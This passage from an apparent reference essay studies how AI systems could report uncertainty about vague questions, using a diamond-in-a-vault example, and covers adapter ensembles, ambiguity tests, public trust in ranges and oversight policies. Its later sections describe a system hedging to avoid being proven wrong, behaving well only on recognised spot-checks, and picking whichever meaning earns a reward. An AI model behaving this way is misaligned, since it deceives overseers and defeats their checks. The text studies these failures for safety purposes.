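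The researchers also checked whether the ranges matched how often the answers were correct. They sorted the multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by the midpoint of the range for the chosen answer. In 24 groups, the share of correct answers fell within the group's average range. In the other six, it fell below that range, so the ranges were too high, or overconfident.

Five adapters are a small sample of the possible ways to fine-tune a model. Adding another can widen a range but never narrow it, so the width depends partly on how many adapters the developers can train. All five were fine-tuned from the same model, so they can share its mistakes. Running all five takes about five times as much compute as running one. The tests cover only short answers.

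### What the adapters disagree about

The five adapters in this credal set learn from the same labels and differ in how developers trained them rather than in the meaning they assign to a word. Suppose 55 per cent of the annotators who label recut diamonds judge by material, and the adapters learn to give "still in the vault" probabilities between 0.53 and 0.57. The lowest probability for "yes" is then 0.53 and the highest for "no" is 0.47, so the system answers "yes" and offers no alternative. The adapters agree because they have all learned the same mixture of annotators' judgements. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that a question can remain ambiguous even when all the adapters agree.

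The adapters could also disagree for the right reason, which is that they have learned different meanings. Suppose the training data contain no recut stones. One adapter might rely on a diamond's shape and another on its material, since both criteria fit the data equally well. For a recut stone, the range might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. But nothing would show which adapter had learned which criterion, or that the disagreement was about meaning.

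*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also uses a credal set to represent ignorance. It describes a system with several adapter heads of different sizes and a separate output for "aleatoric" uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge would not remove.

In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) use the term "credal set" more loosely. They took 500 story prompts, each with ten human stories, and had four small models write stories from the same prompts. For each prompt, they measured how much the ten stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, and plotted the three scores as a point. Their credal set is the convex hull of these points. The best match between a model's hull and the human one scored 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1. The points measure variety, so the set does not give the probability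 of any claim.

### Newer tests of ambiguity

All the models named above are older than those in use in December 2026. Later models may be better at noticing that a question has several meanings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more capable models tend to know more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, though even the strongest model they tested missed many of them. One of their questions is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, so a model that knows only one of the films has only one answer to give.

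In their method, a model lists possible answers and, for each one, rewrites the question so that only that answer is correct. The method keeps an answer if the model gives it again in response to the rewritten question. Two rewritten questions count as equivalent if they have the same answer. This works for names, but it would be too coarse for the diamond. The form precisification and the strict one, which requires both the same cut and the same carbon, each give "no" for a recut stone, so the method would treat them as one clarification, although they give different answers about other stones.

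In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring ambiguity without looking at the answers. Earlier methods have a model rewrite a question in several ways, answer each version, and measure how much the answers vary. Nahum and colleagues show that this can miss ambiguity or find it where there is none. A model that knows little may give the same guess for two different meanings, or different answers to two versions with the same meaning. Their own method groups the rewritten questions by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups. Across three collections of questions, it detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best answer-based method. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1), but the new method needed far less computation.

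For indeterminate questions, neither approach is sufficient. The following table applies both to the diamond, with equal weight on form and material. (These calculations, and the experiment proposed below, are original to this reference.)

| What the system believes | Form | Material | Variation in answers | Variation in meanings | Probability of a borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
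| Untouched or stolen, even chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Recut | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Recut or atoms replaced, even chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |

The variation in answers does not detect the borderline case in the last row. The variation in meanings is 1 bit in every row, because "the same diamond" has two meanings whatever has happened to the stone. But if the diamond is untouched, it is still in the vault under both meanings, so the question has a determinate answer. Whether a question is indeterminate depends on both its possible meanings and the facts.

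### An experiment that varies precisifications

A direct test of the proposal would vary the meaning and the training separately. Developers could write descriptions of what happened to several thousand stones and label each stone once by form and once by material. They would then train five adapters on the form labels and five on the material labels, using the same five combinations of size, learning rate and random sample in each group.

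Each stone then has two measurements. The first is the spread among adapters that learned the same precisification, which reflects ignorance and accidents of training. The second is the gap between the averages of the form group and the material group. If the proposal works, the results should look roughly like this.

| Evidence about the stone | Spread within each group | Gap between the groups |
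|---|---|---|
| Someone certainly recut it | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| A thief had a known even chance of taking it | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Unfamiliar evidence that it may have been stolen | Wide | Near 0 |
| Recut or atoms replaced, even chance | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The adapters would also have to learn the probability that the two labels differ to distinguish the case in the last row from an even chance of theft. The extra question proposed for training on separate labels serves the same purpose.

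More training examples should reduce the spread within each group but not change the gap for recut stones. This would repeat the second half of the letter-shifting experiment, with indeterminacy in place of random noise. More evidence about a particular stone should not reduce the gap on average, because physical evidence cannot narrow a range that comes only from differences in meaning.

The experiment needs two controls. In one, the developers would give all ten adapters the same labels and divide them into two groups at random, which should produce almost no gap. In the other, they would word the form criterion in two ways and train one group on each. A gap between these groups would show that the adapters were responding to the wording, which is the second error that Nahum and colleagues describe.

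Researchers could use less compute by leaving the model unchanged and putting the definitions in the prompt. The model could also write the definitions itself. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) includes instructions for a similar task, in which the model must write two to ten precise versions of an ambiguous question without including possible answers. The versions also can't be yes-or-no questions, so researchers would have to change that rule for the diamond.

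The most demanding test would use questions absent from the training data. Adapters trained only to say whether a diamond was "still in the vault" would be asked whether anyone had destroyed it. For a recut stone, the form group should say yes and the material group no. If the form group said that the diamond was not in the vault but that nobody had destroyed or removed it, those adapters would have learned a rule for one sentence rather than a precisification.

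Diamonds are an easy case because people can state both criteria in a few words. The same experiment with "healthy" or "toxic" would be more informative. If adapters trained on different precisifications of "toxic" differed no more than adapters trained on the same one, a reader would learn almost nothing about the word from the labels.

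## An overseer reading the answer: what a set tells the person in charge

Suppose a model has learned to separate the two meanings of "the same diamond", and the vault's overseer asks it whether the diamond is still there. The model is certain that a jeweller has recut the stone. It could answer in at least four ways. (The comparison of these reports, and the vault examples and calculations that follow it, are original to this reference.)

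| Report | What else could produce it | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "0.5" | An even chance of theft | Sending a guard to find out |
| "Between 0 and 1" | No information about theft | Installing more sensors |
| "{0, 1}" | Two sensors that contradict each other | Looking for the faulty sensor |
| "Yes if recut stones count, no if only the original form counts" | Nothing else | Thinking that the model is unsure whether anyone recut the stone |

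Some readers would also think "{0, 1}" is trivially true, since any diamond is either in the vault or not. Only the fourth report lets the overseer work out that somebody got into the vault with a grinding wheel, which is probably what the overseer most urgently needs to know.

But "if recut stones count" is easy to misread as "if someone recut the stone". The model can prevent this by giving the physical fact first: "Someone recut the diamond last night. It is still in the vault if recut stones count, but not if only the original form counts." The overseer still has to decide which criterion matters, and an overseer who would take the blame for a loss may be quick to decide that recut stones count.

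The fourth report gets harder to read when the facts are uncertain. For the first diamond, it would be "90 per cent if recut stones count, 60 per cent if only the original form counts", and much then depends on how people use the two numbers.

### How people read ranges

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. One text in the first experiment estimated that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others saw a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

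Across all topics in that experiment, people's trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale when they saw only the estimate, 4.31 when they also saw the range and 3.51 when they saw the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. In the pooled data from the four online experiments, the range did lower trust, but only by about a seventh of a standard deviation, while the sentence lowered it by more than half a standard deviation.

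These ranges accompanied a best estimate, which a set of probabilities does not have. One version in the third experiment gave only the range, reporting that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000". This lowered trust in the number by about half a point, whereas the same range beside the estimate of 116,000 had no significant effect. For a recut diamond, the best estimate that would reassure readers is the midpoint, 0.5, but that is also the number most likely to mislead them.

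*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result among 10,519 people in twelve countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both.

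Older results are less reassuring. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about a third of participants in one study of environmental health risks thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while more-educated women were more willing to accept it.

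Readers may hardly notice how wide a range is, and so may not take a wide one as a sign of ignorance. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081 seemed no more uncertain to readers than the same forecast without a range. An overseer might therefore react to "0.4 to 0.6" and "0.2 to 0.8" in much the same way. "Between 0 and 1" may be different, because anyone can see that it covers the whole scale, whereas few people know what a wide range for unemployment would be.

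There is less evidence on whether readers reduce a set to its middle value. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 study by David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten, which found that people who hear several probability phrases in one statement tend to average them. If overseers do this with a labelled answer, "90 per cent or 60 per cent" becomes 75 per cent, "yes or no" becomes 0.5, and the labels achieve nothing. Other readers may choose the part of a range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues mention research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected which values in a range they considered likely.

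All these experiments concern quantities with a true value or events with a definite outcome, so they are only indirect evidence about borderline cases. A direct test would show people the four reports about the diamond and ask whether they would pay a guard to check if it is still there. Anyone who would pay after reading the fourth report has probably misunderstood it.

### Probability words

A chatbot is more likely to answer in words than with a set of probabilities. "It is possible that the diamond is gone" sounds natural but conveys very little. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common.

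Language models use these words somewhat differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave "possible" about 51 on average, against about 37 for people. Most also gave higher numbers to "unlikely" and "improbable", so an overseer who reads that a theft is "unlikely" will tend to assume a lower probability than the model assigns to that word.

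One remedy is a dictionary that translates each model's words into numbers. Duan and colleagues build one by using a model's past answers to find the number for each phrase that best predicts whether an answer is correct. But a phrase may not keep its meaning. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often answers containing a given phrase were right. The share changed considerably from one collection of questions to another, and so did the ranking of the phrases by accuracy. The more accurate models were more consistent, so models newer than GPT-4o, the strongest in the study, may do better.

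Petridis and colleagues also tested consistency by giving each model a number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 was off from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

Even a perfect dictionary would not help with the recut diamond, because it could only translate "possibly" into a probability. The full sentence with both criteria is better, but its length could be a drawback. Petridis and colleagues cite a study in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models and became more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, whether or not the answer was right. The fourth report is the longest, so if a model mistook a thief's square fake for a recut diamond, the careful distinction between form and material might make the mistake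 more convincing.

### Ten vague words in one question

"Is the diamond still in the vault?" has one troublesome phrase, but an overseer may well ask a question with several, such as whether the guards responded promptly to every serious alarm without using excessive force. If each vague word has two readings, ten independent words give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Links between words reduce the number, and if a single choice settled all ten words, only two combinations would remain. Most real questions probably lie between these extremes, but even fifty combinations, each with its own probability, are too many to read.

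The system could report only the lowest and highest probabilities. Suppose there are ten words with two sharpenings each, and one sharpening of each word makes "yes" easier to satisfy in every physical state, whatever the other words mean. Then using all ten harder sharpenings gives the lowest probability and using all ten easier ones gives the highest, so the system needs two calculations instead of 1,024. But many words have no sharpening that is always easier. For instance, neither form nor material is the harder criterion in every physical state.

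Another approach is to start from one combination and change one word at a time, which takes eleven calculations and shows the overseer which words matter. This can miss cases where two words matter only together. Suppose a vault is "secure" if either its door or its hatch is in good order, and both are borderline, the door because of rust and the hatch because of a worn hinge. If the system starts by counting both as in good order, reclassifying only one of them leaves the vault secure. The system has to reclassify both to find that the vault's security is borderline.

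Either shortcut is good enough for a first report, provided the overseer can ask for any particular combination afterwards.

### Keeping related answers together

If the system uses the same label in every answer, the overseer can combine answers without mixing meanings. But the overseer can't tell from the label how the facts are connected. Suppose two diamonds in separate vaults each have a probability of 0.5, by form, of still being there. Those two answers are compatible with different probabilities that both diamonds are safe: 0 if a thief is certain to rob exactly one vault, 0.5 if a gang will rob both or neither, and 0.25 if the thefts are independent.

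Asking about every pair of the twenty diamonds would take the overseer 190 questions and still leave out larger groups. It is more practical for the system to keep its probabilities for the physical states and a written register that defines each label, and to use both to answer combined questions on request. Copies of the system that answer different people need the same register, or they will repeat the trouble with the insurer's and the exhibitor's judges.

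This works only if the overseer thinks of the right combined question and the system answers from one set of probabilities. A partial check is to ask, under each label, for the probabilities that both diamonds are safe, only the first, only the second, and neither. If these don't add up to 1, something is wrong, but the system may be consistently mistaken even if they do.

### Hiding behind a wide answer

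People often hedge to protect themselves. Ulmer and colleagues describe research showing that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. A system rewarded for seeming trustworthy could learn to hedge for the same reason. The answer "It depends on what you mean by 'still in the vault'" sounds thoughtful and is hard to prove wrong, even if a thief has taken the diamond. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could make a person uncertain under any conditions.

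Labels make some of this hedging easier to catch. If a thief has taken the diamond, it is gone by both form and material, so "form 0, material 1" is false, whereas "between 0 and 1" is only uninformative. A system can still avoid commitment by claiming ignorance under each label.

The best remedy is probably to mix in questions whose answers the overseer already knows. If a system hedges on 5 per cent of clear cases, 60 random checks of such cases have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one hedge. But a capable system may recognise the checks and behave well only on those. The checks are also limited to cases people can judge, which excludes the thefts that fool them.

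Penalising every wide answer would be simpler, but it would teach the system to give a confident "yes" or "no" about a recut stone.

### Choosing the precisifications

A system can also give an answer that is too definite. Suppose it earns a reward whenever it can show that the diamond is still in the vault. It can answer by material after the diamond is recut and by form after someone replaces the atoms, so it answers "yes" both times. Each answer is correct on an admissible meaning. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training on that reward would favour whichever criterion gives "yes".

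To prevent this, someone other than the system should write the list of precisifications before anyone knows what happened, and the system should have to answer under each one. But people cannot list distinctions they haven't thought of. For example, radiation can turn a colourless diamond green. The carbon and the cut are still there, so the material and form criteria both give "yes", but the owner might well deny that this is the diamond they locked up. If the reward depends only on those two criteria, nothing discourages the system from choosing a plan that irradiates the stone.

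A second AI system could look for such omissions. Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar critic for errors in training data, which would point out how a human judgement might be wrong. They expect this to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, human judgements and the truth. But a critic rewarded for every objection might invent meanings that nobody uses, such as one on which the diamond is the same only while it faces north. People would then have to reject these meanings, which requires the judgement about admissible meanings that the critic was supposed to support.

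### Steering away from borderline cases

An overseer could avoid many of these difficulties by treating every borderline case as a failure. The system would then carry out a plan only if the diamond would very probably still be in the vault on every listed precisification. This fits with how Christiano and colleagues leave borderline questions out of their problem. The overseer needs only the probability of a clear yes, and nobody has to decide whether a recut diamond counts, because the system would avoid recutting it.

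They recommend similar caution about disagreement. They would train several different reporters and consider a plan problematic if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails in an unfamiliar situation will most likely say what a person would believe, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This argument fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different. The rule also rejects some good plans. If each of 20 reporters independently raises a false alarm about 2 per cent of good plans, the system will reject about a third of them.

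Whether avoiding borderline cases is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Suppose a diamond is worth $1 million untouched and $700,000 recut. It could be stolen from where it is now. A stronger safe would reduce the risk of theft to 1 per cent, but the stone would fit only after recutting, so moving it there has an expected value of 0.99 × $700,000 = $693,000. Leaving the stone alone is worth more if the risk of theft is below 30.7 per cent, so the cautious policy loses no expected value in that range. If the risk is 60 per cent, leaving it alone is worth only $400,000. The policy still forbids recutting, because it treats a recut stone as no better than a stolen one, and the owner loses $293,000 in expected value.

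The owner can make this calculation without deciding whether a recut stone is the same diamond, because the prices are for physical outcomes. So when people know what they value about each outcome, they can choose on that basis and ignore the vague word.

The policy gives no guidance when every option leads to a borderline case. If a patient will remain on the borderline between life and death whatever the doctor does, every treatment counts as a failure, including the best one. The policy can also block ordinary change, because gradual change from one clear case to another usually passes through borderline ones. For example, a system that had to avoid all borderline cases of "child" would have to stop children from growing up.

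Christiano and colleagues hold that something has already gone wrong once people are borderline "alive" or "healthy". This is convincing for whole populations but less so for individuals. Many people are borderline healthy the morning after a successful operation, and a system that steered them away from that state would steer them away from surgery.

The policy also requires the reporter to recognise borderline cases. A reporter trained on majority labels may answer "yes" about a recut stone with complete confidence and never trigger the rule. So developers still need separate labels, or annotators who may select both answers, even if the overseer never sees a set.

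A system could try to learn a concept from clear cases and extend it cautiously. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant suggests that any safety guarantee for this method would come partly from "the assumption of a true decision boundary". A vague word may have no such boundary. Stopping well short of the doubtful region is a reasonable substitute if the system can do without some acceptable plans.

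The policy cannot cover some changes because people have no concepts for them. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain. If the machines make him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it would be plainly false to report that he answered because he learned it at school. But if the machines make him say "7" when asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better account of an ordinary random choice. They hope to deal with such subtle manipulation by other means.

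A less drastic policy is to pause at borderline cases and ask a person. This suits a vault, where such cases are rare and a delay of an hour does little harm. It is much less practical for a website that moderates 10,000 comments a day. If 5 per cent are borderline, somebody has to answer 500 questions a day, and to answer them well that person needs to know which meanings of "toxic" each comment satisfies.
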